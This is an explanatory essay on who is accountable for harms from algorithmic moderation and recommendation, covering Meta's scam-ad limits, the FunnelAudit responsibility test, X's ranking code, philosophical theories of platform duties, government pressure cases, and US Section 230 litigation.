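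A high threshold protects honest businesses from losing their accounts by mistake. Meta also had money at stake. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The manager in charge noted that this limit included revenue lost when Meta blocked harmless advertisements by mistake. Every false alarm therefore reduced the revenue the team could give up to stop real fraud. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's approach.

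### Which part of the system promoted it?

When X recommends a post, several of its 35 sources may have found it. An engineer might switch off one source to see whether the post disappears. If the post stays, that source could still have mattered, because another may have taken its place.

In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough test. They built a recommender with nine sources, called retrieval routes, each offering up to 200 items. One route suggests popular items, for example, and another suggests what similar users liked. In one version of the system, a program combines the nine lists, giving more points to items near the top of each, and keeps the 200 items with the most points. A ranking model then chooses the ten that the user sees.

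The test switches the routes off in every possible combination and reruns all the later steps each time. With nine routes there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations. A route counts as responsible for a result if switching it off would change that result, possibly after some other routes have gone off without changing it. If *k* is the smallest number of other routes that must go off first, the route's degree of responsibility is

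1 / (1 + *k*).

A route that makes the difference by itself has a degree of 1.

In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's top ten. Seven routes had found it, but the ranking model put it fifteenth. Another route, SimpleX-I2I, had not found the film, and switching off that route alone changed nothing. Li and colleagues then switched off three other routes, and the film was still missing. When they switched off SimpleX-I2I as well, the film rose to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had helped to keep it out by giving points to competing films, and the route's degree of responsibility was 1/4.

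In the hypothetical vote on a faulty speech filter, all three people approved it and two approvals were enough. Jiang and Naumov's definition made nobody responsible, whereas the rule in *FunnelAudit* gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If one of them had voted no, the filter would still have gone out, but either of the other two could then have stopped it. The three degrees can add up to 1.5 because they measure how close each person came to being decisive, not each person's share of a fixed amount of blame.

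Li and colleagues applied their test to 258,809 cases drawn from film ratings, reviews of beauty products and purchases from an online shop. In each case, they took an item that a user later chose and examined why the system had or had not put it in that user's top ten. They tried three ways of combining the routes' suggestions. One used an allocator, a program that limits how many items each route can contribute, and for that method they tested the allocator as well as the routes.

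Every item in a top ten had at least one responsible route, because switching off all the routes empties the list. Only 2% to 10% of the missing items had a responsible route or allocator. No combination of switches would have brought the others into the top ten, so the cause lay in a part of the system the test didn't cover, such as the ranking model.

Switching off one part at a time would have found between 0.4% and 7.5% of the responsible parts. A company that switched off each suspected part separately and saw no change therefore could not conclude that none of them was responsible. That conclusion would happen to be true for most missing items, but where some part was responsible, the test would usually fail to find it. Changing the method of combining routes altered whether the item appeared in at most 2.4% of cases. Yet among items that were missing under both methods, the sets of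 responsible routes differed by 21% to 54% on a standard measure of overlap. Engineers can therefore change which part of a system is responsible for leaving an item out without users seeing any difference.

These results come from small reconstructed systems. Li and colleagues checked their calculations by replaying more than nine million outcomes with separate software, and all matched. But that doesn't show how often the same patterns occur on a commercial platform, where the ranking may include some randomness and settings are rarely just on or off. Each new switch also doubles the number of combinations of settings, so X's 35 sources alone would produce about 34 billion for a single request.

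Someone also has to decide which parts to test and what to compare them with. Li and colleagues give this job to a forum in Bovens's sense. If the company decided instead, it could leave out the ranking weights and then correctly report that none of the parts it tested was responsible.

### From a mechanism to a person

Sometimes the code shows what a company chose to do. In March 2023, X's published code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for readers who followed them and by two for readers who didn't. People set those numbers. Bekavac and Mayer found that both multipliers were gone from the 2025 release, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status. Subscribers may therefore still have an advantage, but its size can't be read from the code.

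Showing that such a mechanism affected a particular post takes more evidence. Bekavac and Mayer read X's code but couldn't run the live system, so they can't say which parts were switched on. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Mick found that a switch controlling whether some posts lose credit for replies was still missing from the public code in December.

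The code contains even less about the people involved. X published its September 2025 update as a single change of more than 65,000 new lines, so outsiders can't see which employee wrote which part, or who approved it. One part of that update lets Grok label posts as politically left, right or neutral. A programmer commented in the code that the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and the rest of the published code is consistent with this. But outsiders can't tell from the code who wanted the label, or who at X reads the resulting counts.

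The Meta documents are more useful because they record what people decided and knew. In October 2024 executives presented the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with a plan for what they called a moderate approach to scams. Managers then set a target of cutting scams and other prohibited advertising from an estimated 10.1% of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Stone said the 10.1% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but the documents still identify people whom a court or regulator could question.

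A technical trace can help such a body decide what to ask. Bekavac and Mayer argue that it could also matter for liability, because the main legal protections cover what users post, not the platform's own design. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) report in *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* that in September 2026 a Frankfurt court ruled against Meta over scam advertisements. But a trace can't establish intent or blame, and Li and colleagues say theirs does not try to. To find out who decided, an investigator also needs the settings in force on the day, the logs of what the system did, and the messages in which people argued about where to set the threshold. Researchers can request some platform data under the DSA, but Reuters had to obtain Meta's internal documents on its own.

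## Who should answer: speakers, platforms, engineers, governments or users?

Even with every log, setting and message behind the false accusation in Case B, an investigator would have to decide who owed the doctor an answer. One user wrote the accusation, engineers trained the model that ranked it, managers had that model optimized for attention, and thousands of readers argued with the accusation. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about which of these people should answer, and some would add the government to the list.

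### The person who chose the words

The simplest view is that speakers should answer for what they say. The author of the accusation made it up, or at least didn't check it, and nobody at the platform did either. Holding the author responsible also gives the platform less reason to police what everyone else writes.

But it may seem unfair to blame the author for the two million readers the recommender supplied. Someone who holds the author responsible can reply that authors know posts sometimes spread. Reinhardt (2021), in *Diversity-sensitive social platforms and responsibility*, starts from the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin's view that people are responsible for the possible consequences of their actions, weighted by their probability. Someone who throws paving stones from a bridge onto a busy motorway has done something seriously wrong even if every stone misses. Similarly, the author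 risked damaging the doctor's reputation, and would be responsible for taking that risk even if hardly anyone had read the post.

This reply is less convincing when many people each take a tiny risk. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, imagines a man trapped in a tank. A thousand people each have a button that rewards them for pressing it but has a one in a thousand chance of flooding the tank. If they all press, the man has a 63% chance of drowning, although almost every button does nothing. In a second version, each button adds a litre of water, and the man drowns once the tank holds more than 700 litres.

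Lazar thinks online speech often causes harm through the combined effect of many posts or comments. A thousand posts may each have a very small chance of radicalising someone, and a thousand mildly contemptuous comments may together be unbearable. He holds the platform responsible for combining these contributions into one harm, so he would have it show such posts to fewer people. He thinks banning each contributor would be out of proportion to what any of them did.

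The speaker-first view does not help the woman in Case A, who chose her words well and still bore the loss.

### Bystanders, landlords and arms dealers

In *The Ethics of Social Media*, the political philosopher Howard (2024) accepts that abusive speakers are responsible for their own wrongdoing but denies that this excuses the company that hosts them. He gives two arguments for a moral duty to moderate "wrongful speech", meaning speech that wrongfully harms or endangers people, such as incitement, harassment and dangerous misinformation.

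Howard's first argument is that everyone must protect others from harm when the burden of doing so is reasonable. Just as a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond must pull the child out, a platform that learns of a post encouraging violence must take it down. The duty doesn't require people to hire a network of lifeguards, so Howard thinks the argument supports removing wrongful posts once someone has reported them, but not searching for them.

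The second argument is that a platform is more than a passer-by, because it provides the place where the wrong happens. Howard compares it to a parking garage company that refuses to install proper lighting. The company is complicit in crimes committed there if it could foresee them and didn't take reasonable steps to make them less likely. It doesn't have to want the crimes to happen, just as an arms dealer who knows what a dictator will do with the weapons is complicit in the killings without sharing the dictator's aims. But a taxi driver who drops a passenger at a nightclub is not complicit if the passenger later kills someone in a fight, because the driver couldn't have foreseen it.

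Complicity is more serious than failing to help, so Howard expects platforms to accept a greater burden to avoid it. They must look for wrongful posts and remove the ones they find, but they don't have to find them all. Similarly, a parking garage could guarantee that nobody would commit a crime in it only by closing, which would leave the public with nowhere to park.

Amplifying wrongful speech increases the company's contribution to it. Howard compares a platform that does this to a vendor who sells a terrorist a bigger weapon. A recommender can bring a hateful post to more readers, or it can fill one reader's feed with similar posts and crowd out people who argue against them. A company that overlooks a hateful post with forty readers has failed to stop a wrong. If its recommender then shows the post to a million people, the company has made that wrong worse, even if no employee meant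 to. Howard therefore considers the duty not to amplify stricter than the duty to remove. He measures amplification against a platform where people can find a post only by following its author or searching for it.

Some posts become harmful only because a platform amplifies them along with many others like them. One person's confused question about climate change does no damage, but many such posts together can mislead a whole country. Howard concludes that if the people who wrote them had no reason to expect this and the platform did, the platform is the only wrongdoer. It may not need to remove the posts, because it could be enough to stop promoting them.

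The philosopher Matthew Kramer would object to almost all of this moderation. He argues that the large platforms have become public forums, and that a company which controls a public forum must respect freedom of expression as strictly as a government must. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to allow pornography and spam, and hardly anyone believes it should. Newspapers are also important to public debate, but nobody expects them to print every view. Platforms also can't send anyone to prison, so it may be right to let them restrict speech that governments should leave alone.

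These replies are good arguments against a general ban on private moderation, but they don't help people whose lawful posts a platform removes by mistake. Howard leaves bias in automated moderation for a fuller theory. His account can still cover these people, because he considers burdens on third parties when he asks what a duty can reasonably require. A filter that wrongly removes ten posts for each one it rightly removes may burden other users more than the duty to moderate can justify.

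### What platforms owe the public as a whole

A company could fulfil these duties and still run a feed designed only to hold people's attention. Howard makes this point and adds that platforms probably have civic duties too. Lazar tries to work out what those duties would involve.

He imagines an authority that chooses a community's language and can revise it at any time. The authority can't respect its people's freedom simply by leaving them alone, because every version of the language makes some things easier to say than others. Platforms are in much the same position. They have to show posts in some order, so they can't avoid deciding who gets attention.

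Under Lazar's ideal of communicative justice, platforms should distribute attention in ways that serve people's interests in communicating, such as being heard and learning what is true, while treating them as equals. For speakers, he favours a principle that the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs: talent and effort may affect who succeeds, but nobody should lose the chance for irrelevant reasons such as race. He also wants platforms to serve marginalised audiences no worse than others.

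The public has its own interest in what he calls civic robustness. When someone exercises power, the people affected need to find one another, get accurate information and criticise what is being done to them. On this view, the removal of the video in Case A also wronged people who never knew it existed, because they lost a chance to judge how the police behaved.

But people disagree about what good public communication looks like, so a company that promotes its own idea of it imposes that idea on everyone else. One alternative is a feed that lists the newest posts first. Lazar grants that it treats people more equally in one respect, since nobody judges which posts deserve attention. But users would have to do the tedious work of filtering, and platforms could no longer draw attention to abuses of power. He would prefer platforms to aim at goods that people value whatever their politics,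 with democratic approval for the contested choices that remain.

It is hard to see who could be trusted to do this. Lazar doubts that companies that depend on advertising are suited to it, and says states are often the biggest threats to communicative justice.

### Engineers without the final say

Engineers and model vendors are often the first able to notice a fault. Under Reinhardt's account, people must take precautions against the likely bad consequences of their work. An engineer who discovers that a classifier is unreliable in Tamil and keeps quiet has failed in this duty, even if the classifier never removes the wrong post.

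Vendors can't escape responsibility just because someone else uses their product. Howard thinks ammunition manufacturers should take reasonable steps such as making bullets traceable to their owners. A company that sells moderation software could similarly build it to record which model version flagged each post.

But engineers rarely choose the goals they work towards, and Lazar mentions that a chief executive could tell them to boost particular users. At Meta, the team that vetted advertisers had to keep lost revenue within a limit, whatever its members thought about fraud. An engineer who refuses an instruction may be replaced, and a vendor may have no say over the threshold its client chooses.

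There is good reason not to blame engineers for a business model. They can still answer for what they did control, including what they tested and whether they reported the results honestly to their managers. An engineer's written warning also makes it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody knew.

The public may be wary of leaving developers to answer for AI. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave citizens short scenarios about AI in the public sector, varying who gave an account of a decision and who received it. Participants thought it more legitimate for humans to give the account than AI systems, and for officials who operated a system than for those who developed it. They also thought it more legitimate for citizens to judge the account than for political leaders or experts to do so. The experiment asked about legitimacy,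 not blame, and covered only government. People might feel differently about a company that both develops and operates its own system.

### Governments that ask quietly

When a legislature orders platforms to remove a kind of speech, people know whom to vote against and which law to challenge. The legislature answers for the law, and the platform answers for how it applies the law. An official can get a post removed without any law by pressuring the company, which Americans call jawboning. The post's author then receives a notice that cites the platform's rules and doesn't mention the official.

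In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the plaintiffs accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress their posts. In June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed an injunction against the government, six to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to the order. In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, DiResta (2026) explains that most of the plaintiffs couldn't trace the platforms' decisions about them to anything the government had said. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and regularly used their own judgement. Even the plaintiff with the best evidence, the anti-vaccine activist Jill Hines, could barely connect past restrictions to officials, and she couldn't show that more were likely.

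The Court did not decide whether any official had acted unconstitutionally, but its reasoning shows why the state's role is so hard to prove. If a platform might have removed a post anyway, the official can deny having made a difference, and the company can suggest it was only responding to the government.

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The settlement binds the Surgeon General and two federal agencies, and covers only the plaintiffs' own protected speech on five platforms. Officials may not threaten those platforms with punishment to get the plaintiffs' posts removed, but they may still tell the platforms that a post is false or harmful. The settlement is not an admission that the accusations were true, and DiResta argues that by then the government had a political interest in endorsing them.

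Kassandra Rosado had more success in a case that began in 2026. She ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", which reported on federal immigration agents. According to a Chicago Tribune report in the Miami Herald, Judge Jorge Alonso concluded in April that officials had effectively threatened Facebook and Apple with prosecution unless they took down the group and an app called Eyes Up. He cited statements by Kristi Noem, the former Homeland Security secretary, and Pam Bondi, the former attorney general, calling them "intimations of a threat".

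The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* then barred formal and informal pressure on Facebook to suppress the group. In November the government agreed to stop permanently, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech organisation that represented the plaintiffs.

Alonso had the officials' public statements as evidence. If they had made the same threats in a private phone call, Rosado might never have learned why her group disappeared, and Facebook would have had little reason to tell her. Apple also removed ICEBlock, another app for reporting immigration agents, and in September it was still telling a lawmaker that it had done so for safety (AppleInsider, *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker*, 2026). AppleInsider thought Apple would never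 admit to giving in to the government. Apple's explanation could be sincere, but app developers and users can't check it.

Automation can make the state's role even harder to see. If officials persuade a platform to lower its threshold for removing posts on some subject, the software will then remove posts that no official has seen.

Not every message from an official to a platform is censorship. A health agency should be able to tell a platform that a post recommends a poisonous cure. Howard argues that officials may urge companies to fulfil their moral duties even where the law shouldn't force them to, just as they may urge citizens to vote. The *Murthy* settlement similarly allows criticism and forbids threats. But a company may interpret any request as a threat when it comes from a government that could prosecute it. If officials made their requests publicly, the person who wrote the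 post would at least know whom to challenge.

### Readers who click, share and argue

Users help decide what spreads by clicking on posts, sharing them and joining in when someone is being attacked. Nida-Rümelin holds people jointly responsible for what they do together with a shared aim, but members of an online mob may never have agreed on anything. Reinhardt therefore suggests a separate kind of responsibility for what she calls "aggregated action", in which the total damage may be far out of proportion to the blame any one person deserves.

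Most users can't see how their behaviour affects the ranking or change how it works. Under X's 2023 weights, even a reply calling the accusation in Case B false would have helped it spread. Lazar points out that individual users can't determine how a platform distributes attention, and that someone who leaves a dominant network mainly loses access to the people on it. *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability*, published in *Tech Policy Press*, argues more broadly that blaming users for harm from AI is often unjustified and makes systemic change harder, much as the idea of the responsible consumer drew attention away from climate policy.

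Users can still be blamed for things they understand. A person who shares an accusation without checking it, or adds an insult beneath hundreds of others, can see the problem without knowing how posts are ranked. But a company that relies on users to protect themselves gives the work to the wrong people. As Lazar notes, when a platform leaves users to block their own abusers, the victims have to police the abuse.

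### What the written codes cover

Codes of ethics could settle some of these duties in advance. In *Tackling the challenges of artificial intelligence for public communication*, Porlezza, Amigo and colleagues (2026) collected 435 national and international codes and guidelines and drew their main themes from the texts rather than from a fixed list. The documents covered fields such as journalism, advertising and public relations, and some were meant for users.

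Amigo reports in *AI, public communication and ethics* that only 63 of them mentioned AI or automation, and barely 20 made it a central subject. Among those that discussed AI, the most common requests were for human supervision, transparency, and data confidentiality and security. For accountability, they most commonly recommended continuous evaluation of the AI systems in use.

Such evaluation might reveal that a classifier removes too many innocent posts, but it would not give the woman in Case A anyone to question. The research project behind the study aims to combine the accountability of media organisations with that of citizens, which would give both companies and users some responsibility.

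### Sorting the two cases

| Who answers | Case A: the arrest video | Case B: the false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | nobody, since the woman did nothing wrong | the author, for the lie and the risk that it would spread |
| Platform, on Howard's account | the company, if its filter costs innocent users more than the duty to moderate can justify | the company, if it could foresee that its recommender would spread such lies and took no reasonable steps to prevent it |
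| Platform, on Lazar's account | the company, to the woman and to the public that lost the video | the company, for how it distributes attention |
| Engineers and vendors | whoever ignored or concealed a fault in the classifier | whoever ignored a foreseeable effect of a design they controlled |
| Government | nobody, unless officials pressed for stricter removal | nobody, unless officials pressed the platform to promote or keep the post |
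| Users | nobody, because the software acted without any report | people who shared the accusation without checking it |

The doctor can demand answers from both the author and the company, but the woman in Case A can demand them only from the company, because her case involves no official or careless engineer. In a country that held only speakers responsible, she would have nobody to turn to.

Her position would be worse if the police department had privately asked the platform to be stricter about videos of arrests. The department would then share responsibility for the removal, but the notice she received would still cite only the platform's rule on violent content.

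## Can a platform be sued in the United States for what its algorithm recommends?

The doctor in Case B can sue the user who wrote the accusation, but that user may be anonymous or have no money. The platform can pay, but it has two legal protections in the United States. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects it from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment protects what the platform itself says by limiting what the government can do about speech, including what its courts can award damages for. Judges disagree about whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech or someone else's.

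### What each protection covers

Before 1996, judges had held that online services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts could be liable for the ones they missed. This gave cautious services a reason to remove nothing, which Congress wanted to change. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts this history in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

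Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". Courts apply this to decisions to remove posts as well as to show them. The law doesn't cover anything the service creates itself, so a company's own chatbot is a separate problem. It also has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 blocks a claim if the company could have met its alleged duty only by monitoring other people's posts.

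For years, appeals courts treated recommending a post as part of publishing it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the plaintiffs said Facebook had given Hamas a platform that helped it carry out attacks. The federal appeals court in New York held that arranging and distributing other people's posts was an "essential result of publishing". Another 2019 case concerned a man who died of an overdose after a website notified him that someone had answered his request for drugs. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the notification only helped users communicate, so Section 230 covered it too. Meta relies on both rulings in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

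The First Amendment gives a platform less protection than Section 230 does against someone like the doctor. A newspaper has a First Amendment right to choose its front page, but it can still lose a libel suit if it prints a damaging lie. A platform that had only the First Amendment would be in roughly the same position. It might spend years in court over whether the accusation was false and how careful the company had been, questions that would not matter under Section 230.

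### The question the Supreme Court left open

*Gonzalez v. Google* looked likely to settle whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State's 2015 attacks in Paris, and her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court considered the case alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of assisting the same group.

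In May 2023 the justices ruled unanimously for the companies in *Taamneh*. The anti-terrorism law required knowing and substantial help, and the Court did not find it in software that matched Islamic State videos with interested users as it matched everything else. The Court thought most or all of the Gonzalez family's complaint would fail for the same reason, so it sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

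A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave online, and not to the platform's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same reasoning applies to software that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like".

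Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after TikTok's For You page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but the appeals court revived it in *Anderson v. TikTok*. It reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech, as *Moody* suggested, a suit over the feed isn't about information provided by someone else, which is what Section 230 covers. The judges suggested that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

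In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit read more into *Moody* than the Supreme Court had decided. *Moody* was about whether a state may interfere with a feed. A feed can be a platform's own selection even though every post in it comes from someone else, just as a newspaper chooses which readers' letters to print. But the result in *Anderson* has some appeal, because a company that claims constitutional protection for choosing what people see has little ground to object when it is held responsible for that choice.

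In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed suits that blamed social media for a mass shooting in Buffalo. According to the legal site Casemine, the majority called the law a "Heads I win, Tails you lose" arrangement in the platforms' favour. The majority thought at least one legal protection would always apply, whether a platform was publishing other people's posts or making its own editorial choices.

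Since then, courts have also found a third way to describe what a platform does:

| How the court sees it | Section 230 applies? | First Amendment applies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing other people's posts through editorial choices | yes | yes | New York Appellate Division, 2025 |
| The platform's own speech | no | yes | Third Circuit, 2024 |
| The platform's own conduct, but not speech | no | no | Nevada Supreme Court, 2025 and 2026, on endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications |

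### Suing over the design

The suits covered in the last row treat an app as a badly designed product. In general, a product has a design defect if its maker could have avoided a foreseeable danger with a reasonable change to the design. The plaintiffs try to show that the company could have made the app safer without checking what anybody posted.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is a clear example. Snapchat let users stamp their speed on a photo, and three young men died in a crash after one of them opened the app to record how fast they were going. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because Snap could have removed the speed stamp without reading or deleting any messages.

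A feed is harder to separate from its posts. Nevada's suits against Meta concern endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, posts that vanish after 24 hours, notifications, and the display of likes and other reactions. The state says these features keep young users on the apps longer. Nevada's Supreme Court allowed the suits in April 2026 because they targeted the platforms' design, not the content of the posts.

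The top court in Massachusetts had reached a similar result two weeks earlier, according to WLF's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026), a notice from a legal group that supported Meta. The court applied a two-part test from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Under that test, Section 230 blocks a claim only if it concerns publishing *and* blames the platform for what the published material contains. A state can therefore sue over how much the platform shows and for how long, provided the harm does not come from the posts themselves.

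Meta says this distinction makes no sense. It told the Massachusetts judges that "no one would use" Instagram without users' content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Legal Shield Meets Pivotal Test in Teen Addiction Case*, so nobody could claim to be addicted to Instagram itself. It also argues that nobody can publish posts without deciding how many to show, to whom and for how long. The second argument is hard to answer, but the first doesn't show that every claim against Instagram is about content. A cinema would have no customers without films, yet a customer who fell on its unlit stairs would be suing over the stairs. The distinction is hard to apply when a feed shows a girl with an eating disorder one weight-loss video after another, because the posts and the repetition harm her together.

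Meta also complains that Nevada's judges put its features outside Section 230 because they were Meta's own choices, and then outside the First Amendment because they were *only* Meta's choices. "Each conclusion is wrong, but both cannot be right," it told the Supreme Court. Both can be right, because companies do many things that are neither someone else's speech nor their own. The speed stamp may be one of them. Whether endless scrolling is another depends on whether it is a way of presenting content, like a newspaper's layout, or only a way of delivering it.

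### Two verdicts in March

Juries decided two of these disputes a day apart in early 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for endangering children. In Los Angeles, another jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the verdicts as "signs of cracks" in protections that had made technology companies seem almost impervious.

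The New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses the risks and tries to remove harmful content, though some gets through, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and the court scheduled a second phase of the trial for May.

In Los Angeles, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that the woman had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In June the judge denied Meta and Google a new trial, according to The News International's *Google, Meta appeal for youth social media addiction case denied* (2026).

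A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and neither jury had to decide whether a platform is liable for recommending a particular post. But the Los Angeles verdict shows that a plaintiff can persuade a jury that an app's design harmed her.

### A right to win, but not to avoid a trial

Meta asked a federal judge in California to dismiss claims by states, school districts and families, which were among thousands of suits over young people's use of social media. The judge mostly refused, but found that Section 230 blocked some of the claims because many of the features at issue were part of publishing other people's posts. Meta appealed immediately. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta had to wait until the case was over to appeal, a ruling that could affect every suit of this kind in the western states.

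Normally a company can appeal only after a final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that an appeals court could not usefully review later. For instance, a government official with qualified immunity has a right not to stand trial, and winning an appeal after the trial would not restore that right. Meta said Section 230 gave it a similar right, because the statute provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws.

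The three judges rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 gives it immunity from suit. Congress has used the words "immunity from suit" in other laws, but not in Section 230. The judges thought the phrase Meta relied on might just make sure that the law covered requests for court orders as well as damages. Section 230 gives a company a defence to liability, which it can still raise on appeal after a trial. The federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

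A judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start under Section 230. But if the judge lets the case continue, the company will usually have to hand over documents, answer questions and perhaps go through a trial before the Ninth Circuit will consider whether Section 230 should have blocked the case. Meta can afford this, but Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that smaller services can't, and that they will respond by taking down users' speech. Her employer, the digital rights group EFF, called the result "absurd".

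Litigation is expensive, but it also gives outsiders information. A plaintiff's lawyers can demand far more than an investigator can learn from a platform's public code. The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland a week after the ruling, and the witnesses included Arturo Béjar, a former Meta insider.

The trial ended in its second week, when Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states and add child-safety measures (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta will pay just over $16.8 billion, according to court papers (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026). It must also hire an independent auditor who has "expansive access to information and resources" and can talk to the states' attorneys general (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026).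 A court order will bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

The settlement gives the states money and a source of information. It also means no jury decided whether Meta broke the law, and no appeals court will use this trial to decide how far Section 230 protects platforms.

### Is a personalised feed speech?

A few days before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Judge Edward Davila in San Jose considered the question *Moody* had left open. California's SB 976 bars children from using what it calls "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent and limits their use to an hour a day by default. The definition covers almost any feed with personalised recommendations. Meta, YouTube and TikTok asked Davila to block the law while they challenged it.

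He refused, because the companies had not yet shown that their personalised feeds were expressive. Their software used people's viewing history and other data to predict what would interest them, and he wrote that relying on its "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment". Companies with better evidence might still persuade him. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had already ruled against another part of the same law, holding that California could not require platforms to hide like counts from children by default.

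In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argues that the ruling is inconsistent because it protects a platform's decision to take a post down but not its decision to recommend one. *Moody* did not decide the issue of recommendations, and Justice Barrett raised a question without answering it, so in his view Davila treated an open question as if the Supreme Court had settled it. Masnick also disputes the science behind the word "addictive" and compares the law with earlier attempts to control children's access to television and video games.

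He argues in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) that the law should cover recommendations as well. In an August post on Techdirt's *section 230* page, he writes that the law's true benefit is getting bogus cases thrown out as early as possible. On that view, a rule that protects hosting but not ranking would have little value, because a platform must put posts in some order and almost any plaintiff could describe a complaint about a post as a complaint about where it appeared.

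This is a good reason not to make every recommendation a source of liability, but it is less persuasive as an account of what ranking software does. People at X chose how much a likely reply adds to a post's score, which supports Masnick's view that a feed contains human judgements. But a reader learns nothing about the company's opinions from the weight on replies, and a company might choose that weight only because arguments keep people on the app.

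Most large feeds respond to user behavior and also apply content standards. X, for example, ranks posts by predicted reactions but also filters for gore and spam, so its feed doesn't respond only to what users do. Read literally, the footnote in *Moody* may describe very few real feeds.

Companies also benefit from describing their software differently in different cases. In *Taamneh*, it helped the platforms that their systems matched people with content regardless of what it was. In a case before Judge Davila, a similar description hurt them. A platform that wants First Amendment protection has to say that it cares what people see, and a jury may then ask why it showed so little concern about a dangerous post.

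The Knight First Amendment Institute has proposed a compromise under which Section 230 would cover recommendation software unless the platform materially contributes to the illegality beyond amplifying the speech. Platforms would keep their protection for choices inseparable from publishing, but not for design or engineering choices that cause harm. Judges would still have to decide whether a ranking weight is inseparable from publishing or is a design choice.

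### The Buffalo ruling and the problem of causation

In May 2022, Payton Gendron, a white gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued many companies, accusing them of helping to radicalise him by building platforms that promoted extreme content and encouraged compulsive use.

In this litigation, New York's middle-level court had said that platforms would always have at least one protection. On 23 November 2026 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, but it gave a different reason for dismissing the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the majority held that the shooting was not "a natural and foreseeable consequence"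 of how those companies had designed their platforms.

To prove causation in American injury law, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that it was a foreseeable enough result for the defendant to be liable. The second requirement is called proximate cause, and a stranger's crime often defeats it. The Court of Appeals thought Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

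Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote and explained her reasons separately. The legal scholar Goldman (2026) sets them out in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. Halligan noted that Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly, and she knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She reasoned that if a correlation between social media use and a type of harmful act were enough, companies could be liable for an enormous range of their users' actions. She also noted that the plaintiffs themselves treated racist content as a necessary link between the platforms and the murders.

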